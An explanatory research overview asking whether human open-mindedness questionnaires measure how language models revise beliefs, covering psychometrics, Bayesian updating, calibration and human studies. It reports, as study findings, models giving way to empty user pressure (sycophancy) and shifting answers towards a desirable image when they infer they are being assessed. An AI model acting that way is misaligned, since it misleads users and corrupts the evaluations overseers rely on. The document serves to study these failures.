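# Whether human open-mindedness questionnaires measure belief revision in language models

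## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Open-mindedness questionnaires are short lists of statements that psychologists use to estimate how willing people are to look for evidence against their own views and to give it weight, a disposition called actively open-minded thinking (AOT). The questionnaires rely on self-report, meaning that respondents rate their own views and habits rather than being observed as they reason. A large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text, can fill in the same questionnaires because they consist of written statements with a list of permitted answers, and its answers can be added up to give a score. The question is whether that score carries any information about belief revision in the model, meaning how its answers, or its confidence in them, change after new information.

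*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) recommends a 13-item scale that includes the statement "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information." A model might pick "agree strongly" and then, in a new conversation, tell a user that Norman Rockwell painted *Nighthawks*. It might repeat that answer after the user pastes in the catalogue entry from the Art Institute of Chicago, which owns the painting and credits Edward Hopper. In another conversation, the same model might correctly answer Hopper, then switch to Rockwell when the user writes only "I think that's wrong".

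He, Xu and colleagues (2026) name both failures in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*. "Contextual stubbornness" is keeping an earlier answer when the supplied information warrants a different one, and "sycophancy" is giving way to a user's pressure when nothing supports it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, splits a user's reply into a speech act (asking again, agreeing, calling the answer wrong) and a payload, which is any replacement answer it contains. The objection in the example, "I think that's wrong", is nearly pure pressure because it has no payload.

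Good belief revision means changing an answer when the evidence warrants it and keeping it otherwise. A model that never changes its answers avoids sycophancy only by being stubborn, and one that changes its answer at every prompt avoids stubbornness only by being sycophantic. A questionnaire that measured only a general readiness to change one's mind would therefore not show whether a model revises its beliefs well.

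### From a score to a claim about behaviour

Getting from "agree strongly" to a claim about how a model revises its beliefs takes three inferences:

1. The model's answers reflect a stable trait of that model.
2. That trait is the one the questionnaire measures in people.
3. The trait shows in what the model does when it meets evidence.

A questionnaire can fail to measure a model's belief revision in three separate ways. The model might have a response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, so that its answers reflect no view about evidence. Its answers might be consistent across occasions but come from a habit of endorsing anything that sounds reasonable, which is a real regularity but not open-mindedness. Or the model might have something close to the human trait, a settled endorsement of the norm that evidence should change minds, but fail, as people also do, to follow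 that norm when given actual evidence, such as a catalogue entry.

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving human tests to AI systems. It compares the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well return a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. The paper gives two reasons for the problem. Psychologists tune a questionnaire on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. The trait itself is also an abstraction from human behaviour, so it may not be a sensible way to categorise a model's behaviour.

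A questionnaire score could still predict belief revision in models without measuring the human trait. This would happen if higher-scoring models handled evidence better only because more capable models do better at both. Such a score might be enough for someone choosing between models, but not for a psychologist who wanted to say that models have actively open-minded thinking.

The argument can also fail in a subtler way, because two sound studies may not support a combined conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's remark that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and adds that somebody first has to show that the links form a chain. Suppose one team finds consistent questionnaire answers in a model given persona prompts, which are instructions to answer as a described character, and another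 team finds good belief revision in the same model without a persona. Both teams write "the model", but the first team's result is about the model playing a character. To combine the results, somebody would still have to show that the questionnaire answers stay consistent without the persona.

### The vocabulary of questionnaires

Psychometrics, the science of building and checking psychological tests, has a standard term for each of these worries.

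An agreement scale is the set of graded answers a respondent can choose from. Stanovich and Toplak's runs from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 6 ("agree strongly") with no neutral point. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "A person should always consider new information", counts towards the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", counts against it. To score a reverse-keyed item on a six-point scale, the researcher subtracts the answer from 7, so a 6 becomes a 1. Five of the 13 items are forward-keyed and eight are reverse-keyed. A respondent who marks 6 for every item therefore scores 5 × 6 + 8 × 1 = 38 out of a possible 78, well short of a high score.

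Open-mindedness is a latent trait, meaning an unobserved property that researchers assume causes the answers to a questionnaire. In the usual model, which Sühr and colleagues write out, the answer to an item equals a baseline for that item, plus the trait multiplied by a weight, plus noise. Someone high on the trait tends to agree that people should consider new information and to disagree that "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom", and the shared cause explains why the two answers go together. For a language model, the shared cause is a hypothesis, because answers can go together for other reasons.

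Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. The most common index of it is Cronbach's alpha, which Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, describe as a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how closely the items of a test hang together. For a test with k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha rises. A high alpha can also be due in large part to the number of items. If 13 items of equal variance have an average correlation of 0.30, alpha is about 0.85, but with four items and the same average correlation, it is about 0.63. Stanovich and Toplak report an alpha of 0.84 for their own scale, calculated from 12 of its 13 items.

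Alpha describes the scores of one particular sample, so a good alpha from human respondents doesn't carry over to models. Tavakol and Dennick advise researchers to recalculate it each time they give the test. Alpha also requires respondents who differ from one another, so it can't be calculated from one model that fills in the form once. Researchers must either test many models or make one model's answers vary. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, did the latter by giving a model each item under 1,250 combinations of short biographies and instructions, though it is debatable whether a biography in the prompt creates a new "respondent". Because alpha comes from a single sitting, researchers also need test–retest reliability to show that a trait is stable. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and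 Validating Scales*, define this as the consistency of scores across time.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Thirteen rewordings of "I enjoy coffee" would have a high alpha but would not measure open-mindedness. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after. Correlations are one kind of evidence for it. An open-mindedness score should rise and fall with other measures of open-mindedness and correlate only weakly with, for example, enjoyment of parties.

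Psychologists disagree about whether validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores or to the test itself. Jebb, Ng and Tay (2021) describe both views in *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances*. On the first view, evidence can support an interpretation for one group of respondents but not for another. On the second, a test is valid only if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. This second standard is hard to meet for a language model, because someone would have to show that something in the model varies and causes differences in its answers. Even on the first view, evidence from human respondents doesn't justify interpreting a model's score in the same way.

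Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour that researchers measure separately. To test it, a team could give the questionnaire to 30 models and then run a behavioural task, which measures what a respondent does rather than how it describes itself. The team might count how often each model corrects a wrong answer after reading a good source, and how often it abandons a right one after an empty objection. If the higher-scoring models did better on both counts, the score would have predictive validity for belief revision. The score could easily lack this validity, and Serapio-García and colleagues make the same point about agreeableness scales, on which a model's answers may be reliable without reflecting any tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

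### How far a belief should move

A museum's catalogue more or less settles who painted a picture it owns. Most evidence is weaker, and then it matters how far a belief moves as well as whether it moves. Bayes' rule supplies the standard. It works on credences, the probabilities that a person or a model assigns to claims, and Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, calls it the formally optimal rule for revising opinions on the basis of new information. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, apply the same yardstick to language models. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

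P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H), the prior, is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the credence a reasoner should hold afterwards. The change from the prior to this new credence is the Bayesian update.

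Two urns make this concrete. In the first, 70% of the balls are red, and in the second 30% are red; the rest are blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, draws a ball, shows it and puts it back. Before the draw, the credence in the first urn should be 0.50. If the ball is red, it should become

(0.70 × 0.50) / (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

Now 0.70 is the prior for the next draw. A second red ball from the same urn raises the credence to (0.70 × 0.70) / (0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.845. The second ball is as strong evidence as the first, but it moves the credence less. Each red ball multiplies the odds on the first urn by 7/3, from 1:1 to 7:3 to 49:9, and the same multiplication raises the credence less as it nears 1. A blue ball multiplies the odds by 3/7, so a blue ball on the third draw would bring the credence back to exactly 0.70.

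The same arithmetic applies when a user objects. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 in its answer, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones (invented figures). An objection is then weak evidence against the answer, and the credence should fall to (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.75. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection would carry no information and the credence should stay at 0.90. Dropping the answer would be an overreaction in both scenarios. But a test that records only the final answer would not distinguish a model that correctly lowered its credence to 0.75 from one that left it at 0.90.

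### Calibration is a different achievement

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from calibration. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, calculates it by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better on both measures.

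Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers and 60% confidence in the other five, and three answers in each bin are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared errors sum to 3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² = 1.65 in the 90% bin and 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.20 in the 60% bin. Dividing the total, 2.85, by ten gives 0.285.

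A second model with the same six right answers could state 60% confidence every time. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that grade steps of reasoning, warns that measures based on bins can reward this collapse to the average. The second model's Brier score is 0.24, better than 0.285 but far from zero, because the Brier score also penalises uninformative confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day of the year. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster may be calibrated, but the predictions are not very useful.

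Such a forecaster also never updates, so good calibration doesn't imply good belief revision. The urn example shows that good belief revision doesn't imply good calibration either. In each of many rounds, a fair coin picks the urn, and three reasoners each see one ball and state their credence that it came from the first urn. One ignores the ball. Another applies Bayes' rule from the correct prior of 0.50. The third also applies Bayes' rule correctly, but starts from the mistaken belief that the coin picks the first urn nine times in ten.

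| Reasoner | Credence after red | Credence after blue | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ball | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The reasoner who ignores the evidence is perfectly calibrated. The reasoner with the bad prior changes its belief exactly as much as the rule prescribes for that prior, but it is badly calibrated. After a red ball, it gives a probability of 0.95 that the ball came from the first urn, when this is true only 70% of the time.

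Calibration also does not guarantee that a model's credences are consistent with one another. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, point out that calibration averages over many cases, so a well-calibrated system can still give a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests language models separately against the norms of probability and the norm of calibration.

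Calibration and belief revision require different experiments. A researcher can measure calibration by pooling thousands of unrelated answers, each with a stated confidence, without showing the model any new evidence. To measure belief revision, the researcher needs the model's answer or credence on the same question before and after it sees new evidence, and an independent basis for judging how much that answer or credence should have changed.

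## Open-mindedness questionnaires and what they predict in people

The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s as a standard for good thinking on any subject. The questionnaires came later, and knowing his theory makes them easier to understand.

Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, divides thinking into search and inference. Someone choosing a flat searches for possibilities (the flats on offer), evidence (the rent, the noise from the street) and goals (a short journey to work), and then infers which flat is best. Search is worth continuing as long as its expected benefit justifies the effort. Neither search nor inference should favour the flat the person already prefers. Confidence should be high only if somebody has examined the alternatives and the evidence clearly favours one. Constantly changing one's mind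 isn't a virtue by this standard, and looking for more evidence is a waste when nothing could alter the choice.

People often fall short of the standard, though apparently not because they lack the ability. Baron describes an experiment in which David Perkins and colleagues asked students to write down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money would improve public schools. Most students gave more arguments for their own side than for the other. When the researchers told them to try harder, they found few new arguments for their own side but many for the other. They could have thought of these arguments earlier but hadn't looked for them. Psychologists call this tendency to search for and interpret evidence in one's own favour "myside bias".

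### The scale and its versions

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first AOT questionnaire in 1997. According to Stanovich and Toplak, it combined new items with items from existing scales of dogmatism, categorical thinking and openness to experience. In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine items about whether people should give up a belief when evidence goes against it. By 2007 the questionnaire had 41 items, ten of them about belief revision. The group later cut it to 30 for a large battery of rationality tests, removing most of the borrowed material.

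Other researchers wanted a shorter questionnaire. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) used seven items that Baron had selected and edited to suit adults in general rather than students. One reverse-keyed item is "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions". In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) assembled eight items specifically about evidence, such as the reverse-keyed "No one can talk me out of something I know is right". They say these items measure a "meta-belief", a belief about when beliefs should change.

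Baron's own scale has since grown to 11 items. The reference page *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* lists them all, including "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong."

| Version | Items | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Long form (2007) | 41 | Includes items on dogmatism, categorical thinking and openness |
| Haran and colleagues (2013) | 7 | Short form for adults in general |
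| Rationality battery (2016) | 30 | Drops most borrowed items and adds some on acting for good reasons |
| Pennycook and colleagues (2020) | 8 | Concentrates on evidence and belief change |
| Baron's current version (2021) | 11 | Has more items on overconfidence and fewer on myside bias |
| Stanovich and Toplak (2023) | 13 | Replaces the word "belief" with "opinion" or similar |

A study that reports "an AOT score" may have used any of several rather different questionnaires. About a quarter of the items in the 41-item form concern belief revision, compared with five of the seven in one short form that Stanovich and Toplak examined.

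### Statements about how people should think

Very few of these items describe what the respondent does. In the 13-item version, only two are in the first person, including "I like to think that my actions are motivated by sound reasons". The other eleven are general claims about good and bad thinking, as are all the items in Baron's 11-item version. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* states that Baron's short scale "is not a measure of thinking itself" and was meant to show that how people think is related to how they believe they should think.

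Baron argues that people's beliefs about good thinking affect what they do, which is a reason to expect such a questionnaire to predict behaviour. Someone who sees changing their mind as a weakness, for example, has a reason to avoid contrary evidence. Baron's support for this is mostly correlational. People who endorse the norms of open-minded thinking tend to do better on tests of many known errors of judgement, including neglect of base rates, the gambler's fallacy and overconfidence.

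Cleverness or education could explain why some people both endorse the norms and do well on the tests. Scores on Stanovich and Toplak's 30-item scale correlated with all 20 tests in the rationality battery, and they predicted performance on 17 of them even after controlling for cognitive ability. This weakens the objection but doesn't show that the norms cause the better performance. A training experiment is closer to the evidence Baron's argument needs. Baron cites one in which Burcu Gürçay-Morris used a short module to teach people the value of AOT, which reduced overconfidence somewhat, at least in the short term.

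### Neighbouring traits

Need for closure is the desire for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity. It overlaps with AOT, since some AOT items are about tolerating indecision, but the two are distinct. A detective who hates an open case may search hard for evidence against the main suspect, while a person happy to leave a question open may never look at any evidence.

Intellectual humility means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and appreciating what other people know, whereas actively open-minded thinking (AOT) concerns how a person treats evidence and alternatives. The two should often go together, but a person could admit to knowing little about vaccines and still not read anything about them.

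The trait most easily confused with AOT is openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" broad dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality. Christopher Soto and Oliver John call it "Open-Mindedness" in the BFI-2, a 60-item inventory they published in 2017. The items for this trait cover intellectual curiosity, creative imagination and sensitivity to art and beauty. A person can be creative and love art without ever reconsidering a political opinion.

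Haran and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.23 between AOT and openness to experience. They used a very brief personality questionnaire, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger, but the two traits are not interchangeable. Despite its name, the BFI-2's "Open-Mindedness" scale measures openness to experience, so a language model's score on it is evidence about a trait related to AOT, not AOT itself.

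### Gathering information

The best-known evidence that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicts behaviour comes from three online studies by Haran and colleagues. In one, 183 people saw a screen of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds. They could look again as often as they liked before guessing which type of object was the most common and giving a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. The ranges contained the right number only 52% of the time, so people were overconfident on average.

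People with higher AOT scores looked more often and did better. The score explained 6.3% of the variance in looking (a correlation of about 0.25), 3.2% of the variance in correct guesses (about 0.18) and 8.1% of the variance in how often the ranges were right (about 0.28). The study also measured enjoyment of effortful thinking, perseverance, and the tendency to hold out for the best option, but only AOT predicted both looking and performance.

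The researchers then gave 220 new participants a fixed two, five or eight looks at each screen instead of letting them choose, and AOT no longer predicted accuracy. High scorers in the earlier study had apparently done better because they collected more information, not because they used it better. This result counts against using the scale to measure belief revision, but not decisively, because participants had no opinion about the balls before they saw them and so had nothing to revise. The researchers left the question of whether AOT improves Bayesian updating to future research.

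In the last study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from a past season and could request up to ten facts about each game. Higher scorers again requested more facts. In the six games that the team with the better record won, they also made more correct predictions (AOT explained 4.3% of the variance) and were less overconfident (4.1%). The other four games were upsets, where the facts favoured the losing team. In those games, people who requested more facts made fewer correct predictions (a correlation of −0.50), and higher AOT scorers did no better. A test that scores only correct answers will therefore sometimes penalise people who reason well from the evidence.

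### Correcting mistakes

Sinclair, Stanley and Seli (2020), in *Closed-minded cognition*, come closer to measuring belief revision. They mainly studied right-wing authoritarianism, a disposition to submit to authority and be hostile towards people who break social norms, but they also measured AOT. Participants judged whether each of 120 statements was true or false, rated their confidence and were then told the correct answer. Eighty of the statements were popular myths, such as that salt makes water boil faster. The researchers retested participants on half the statements the same day and on the other half a week later, and counted how many errors each participant had corrected.

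People with higher AOT scores corrected more of their errors in the original sample of 123 people (p < 0.001) and in a replication with 155 (p = 0.003). In an earlier pilot, AOT scores and correction correlated at 0.36. Authoritarianism predicted fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.20 in the original sample. Political conservatism did not predict correction in either sample.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The instructions at retest told participants to answer on the basis of the feedback they had received, so a participant with a good memory could score well without believing the correction. People with higher AOT scores had also got more statements right at the start (correlations of 0.34 and 0.19), so general knowledge or care with the task may explain some of the result. Finally, few people have much invested in facts such as the boiling point of salted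 water, so the result may not extend to beliefs they care about.

In *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024) studied beliefs that people care about more. They recruited 495 Americans who did not reject the claim that vaccines can be unsafe for healthy children, and 389 who gave some credence to the claim that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged against Donald Trump. Participants completed three intellectual humility scales and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They could then open as many as five short texts with arguments against the belief before rating it again.

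Participants opened about 30% more texts about vaccines and 28% more about the election for each extra point on the seven-point humility scale. Those who opened more texts also lowered their belief more, but humility did not significantly predict the drop in belief. The estimated extra drop per point of humility was 0.4 points out of 100 for vaccines (p = 0.305) and 1.4 for the election (p = 0.068). In the vaccine study, average belief was 47.6 before the texts and 47.7 after them, so there was hardly any revision to predict.

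Two months later, 198 of the election participants answered again, and this time humility did predict a larger drop in the belief that the election was rigged, by about 5.9 points per point of humility (p = 0.003). But the humbler participants had started out more convinced, by about 6.0 points per point of humility, so the larger drop roughly cancelled the initial difference. The texts in the experiment did not account for the later drop. Response bias might explain part of the pattern, because someone inclined to pick high numbers one day would score high on both humility and the election belief, and the association would fade by the next sitting. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest instead that humbler people paid more attention to the evidence that emerged over those two months.

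### How small an effect can be

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, to keep either side from choosing tasks and questionnaires that suit its theory. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conservatives, or extremists of any kind, hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people.

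The team began with 44 ways of measuring rigidity, including questionnaires on intellectual humility and need for closure. The only one acceptable to everyone was a behavioural task that measures how far people change a belief when they see evidence. Participants rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read that university research supported it, and rated it again. The team had chosen the statements and universities in advance to avoid favouring either side.

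Across two studies with 6,181 participants, most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, ratings rose by an average of 18 points among conservatives and 20 among liberals. In the combined data, each additional standard deviation of self-described conservatism was associated with about 0.6 to 1.0 points less movement, and each standard deviation of extremism with about 1.0 to 1.5 points less. Movement varied by roughly 20 points between people, so the correlations are below 0.1. Some of these effects were statistically significant, as tiny effects can be in a sample this large, but Bowes and colleagues doubt that they have much practical use.

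Ideology is not the same as open-mindedness, and AOT might well predict movement better, but this result comes from a test of a famous claim about personality and rigidity that the claim's critics helped design. The measure also has a limitation that matters for language models. It always counted more movement as better and had no Bayesian standard for how far one reported finding should move someone, so a participant who went from 0 to 100 after a single blog post would have earned the top score.

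### Faults in the questionnaires

Several studies with short AOT forms reported correlations of around −0.6 or −0.7 between AOT and religiosity. These looked too strong, since they would make religious commitment and closed-mindedness nearly the same thing. Stanovich and Toplak, who had usually found −0.25 to −0.40 with longer forms, traced much of the gap to the word "belief" in the items. Asked whether beliefs should change with evidence, a religious respondent may think of belief in God, while a secular one thinks of something like a preference for Pepsi over Coke, so the secular respondent gets an easier question. In one study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the correlation from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they missed the problem for years, perhaps because everyone who wrote the items was secular.

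It is also doubtful that the questionnaires measure a single trait. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2018) used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people answer in similar ways, and needed four factors to describe the 41-item form. Only the factor made up mainly of belief revision items was substantially related to superstition or trust in alternative medicine. Stanovich and Toplak had already dropped most of the items that made up the other three factors, and they report a single dominant factor for 12 of their 13 recommended items. But that result comes from the earlier scale, before they reworded several of the items, so it does not test the final questionnaire.

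Short forms also tend to be less reliable, unless their items are very similar. Stanovich and Toplak describe the reliability of those in the religiosity studies as modest. Pennycook and colleagues nevertheless report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for their eight items in a sample of 375. That alpha implies an average correlation between items of about 0.46, compared with about 0.30 for the 12 items with an alpha of 0.84. Several of the eight items nearly restate one another, which would explain the difference. This repetition makes the scale more reliable, but it also means the scale covers less of Baron's idea.

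Most people also rate themselves highly. In the same sample, the average score was 70 out of 100, and only 19% of participants scored at or below the midpoint. It is easy to agree that evidence matters when the question doesn't mention a specific belief.

The most damaging finding is that AOT scores did not predict who showed less myside bias, which AOT is supposed to counteract. Stanovich and Toplak review the studies behind this finding, in which people generated arguments or judged evidence on issues they cared about. In one study of climate change, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more than those with low scores, but a later study did not find this.

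Their explanation is that people treat convictions differently from ordinary beliefs. Most people would accept being told that roses on some other planet are always brown, but they would argue if told that left-handed people there are morally inferior. An AOT score may predict how people handle the first kind of claim but be of little use for the second. Myside bias also varies more between beliefs than between people, so someone who is stubborn about taxes may be reasonable about nuclear power. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that to learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue, researchers must give them contrary evidence and observe how they respond: "You cannot just ask people on a questionnaire".

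### The Ideological Turing Test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed another behavioural test in 2011, the Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to pass as a political opponent. It is based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a human in conversation. For example, a supporter of strict gun laws writes the best case a sincere opponent would make against them. Real opponents then read the essay alongside essays by people on their own side and guess which are genuine. The writer passes if the judges can't tell the difference.

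To pass this test, the writer has to know the other side's reasons and present them in a form that the other side recognises. Agreeing that open-mindedness is good isn't enough, and the task is hard for someone who has only ever looked for arguments in favour of their own view. But the test involves no new evidence and no change of mind, so a skilled barrister could pass it every time without ever revising a belief. It would be an even weaker test of belief revision in language models, which can write in an assumed voice on request.

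### The size of link to expect

The most useful figures for AOT are the correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 that Haran and colleagues found when people controlled how much information they gathered. Sinclair and colleagues found a higher correlation of 0.36 in a pilot, but early estimates from small studies often shrink. When people could not choose how much to look at, or when the issue was one they had convictions about, the correlation was close to zero. It is therefore reasonable to expect a correlation of about 0.2 in a test on models, if the questionnaire works in models as it does in people.

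The length of the updating task matters too. Bowes and colleagues found that about 25% of the variance in updating lay between people, with most of the rest specific to a person's response to a particular statement. One statement is therefore a poor measure of how readily somebody updates in general. Suppose the true correlation between AOT and updating is 0.30, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.84. Measurement error shrinks the correlation that a researcher will observe:

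observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of task).

With a single statement, the task's reliability is 0.25 and the expected correlation is 0.14. Averaging four statements raises these to 0.57 and 0.21, and averaging 40 raises them to 0.93 and 0.27. Models are easier to study in this respect, because they can answer hundreds of statements, while people tire long before the fortieth.

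The number of respondents is harder to increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 194 independent respondents, or about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. A study of 30 models would have the same chance only if the true correlation were about 0.49, well above any found for AOT in these human studies. Finding no correlation in such a study would therefore be only weak evidence against a modest one.

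## How a language model answers a questionnaire item

A study that compares 30 models on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) must first turn each model's output into a number. For example, the reverse-keyed item "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" appears in both Baron's 11-item questionnaire and the 13-item one by Stanovich and Toplak. To score a model on this item, the researcher makes several decisions between writing the prompt and recording the score, and any of them can change the result.

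### From prompt to score

The prompt usually contains an instruction to answer as a respondent, the statement and the permitted answers. Baron's version has five answers, from 1 ("Completely disagree") to 5 ("Completely agree"). A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including each of the five answers. In an invented example, the probabilities for answers 1 to 5 are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01.

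The researcher can record the most probable answer, which is 1. Ordinary chat software draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, so it would return 1 a little more than half the time and occasionally 4. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most probable answer. A researcher with access to the probabilities can also skip the draw and average the answers, weighting each by its probability, which gives 1 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.66. Because agreement with this item counts against open-mindedness, the researcher then subtracts the result from 6. The model scores 5 if the researcher uses the most probable answer and 4.34 if the researcher uses the weighted average.

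Published studies differ in how they give questionnaires to language models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sends each item in a separate request with no memory of earlier answers, asks the model to answer with one of six phrases, uses a temperature of 0.7 and repeats the questionnaire ten times. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) presents the items one after another in their original order, after a long instruction that tells the model what identity and stance to answer from. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) starts a new conversation for every item and takes the most probable answer.

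Asking each item in a new conversation keeps one answer from influencing the next. If earlier items stay visible, the model can match its new answers to its old ones, and its answers will look more consistent for that reason alone. People also remember their earlier answers, so neither procedure is obviously right. But a researcher who wants to use consistency as evidence of a trait has good reason to use a new conversation for each item.

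Small changes to the text also affect a model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, summarise two studies from 2024. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options. Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues found that models' answers change with rewordings that don't affect people's answers. A researcher who gives an AOT item in only one wording and layout therefore can't tell how much of the answer is due to the statement's content.

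A model's score also depends on whether the researcher reads text or probabilities. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", a kind of language model that appeared in September and October 2026 and returns a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna comes in both forms. Its tendency to agree was 0.53 human standard deviations above the human average when it wrote out its answers and 1.48 above when it returned probabilities. The two runs also used different prompts and settings, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both services ran the same underlying model, so the form of the answer may explain only part of the gap.

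### Why a model might give the open-minded answer

A language model might strongly disagree that changing your mind is a sign of weakness and strongly agree that people should revise their conclusions in response to new information. A tendency to revise its own beliefs would explain these answers, but there are several other possible explanations.

The simplest explanation for a language model's open-minded answers is that the questionnaire's norms are widely praised. Textbooks, newspaper columns and advice to students all recommend an open mind, and hardly anyone writes in favour of ignoring evidence. A model that has learned to predict such text will give the approved answer a high probability.

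A respondent may also choose whatever answer makes the best impression, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in language models in 2024. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's summary, models shifted their answers to Big Five personality questionnaires towards the desirable end when they could infer that they were being assessed. Those models are now well out of date, but later work has found a related effect.

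Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people and had nine models answer 60 personality statements as each person, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make the best possible impression. The researchers divided the average shift in each trait score between the two conditions by the standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 people. When the models rated statements one at a time on a seven-point scale, the shift was consistently large.

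The researchers then presented the same statements in pairs. The two statements in each pair were almost equally desirable but described different traits, and the model had to choose the more accurate one. This greatly reduced the shift, and the scores still largely matched the personalities written into the descriptions. A similar AOT questionnaire might pair "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" with an equally admirable statement about keeping promises, so that a model couldn't get a high score by approving of everything good.

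This experiment shows that models can improve their image when told to, but not how much they do so unasked. If a model already gave the most admirable answers under the honest instruction, it would have no room to shift, and the method would record little social desirability. This could plausibly happen with AOT items, because most have an obviously admirable answer.

Familiarity with the questionnaire may also affect a model's answers, since psychologists publish their items and scoring rules online. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They hid the most informative word in each item, and the models supplied it correctly 39% of the time on average. GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. But when they asked for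 a whole item by its number, the average reply was no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would have been.

Models were much better at identifying which trait or value an item measured. Their average accuracy score was 0.94 out of 1, where guessing among five traits would give 0.2. Han and colleagues also told models to answer so that they would get a particular score. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers. So a capable model doesn't need to have memorised an item to identify which answer earns a high score.

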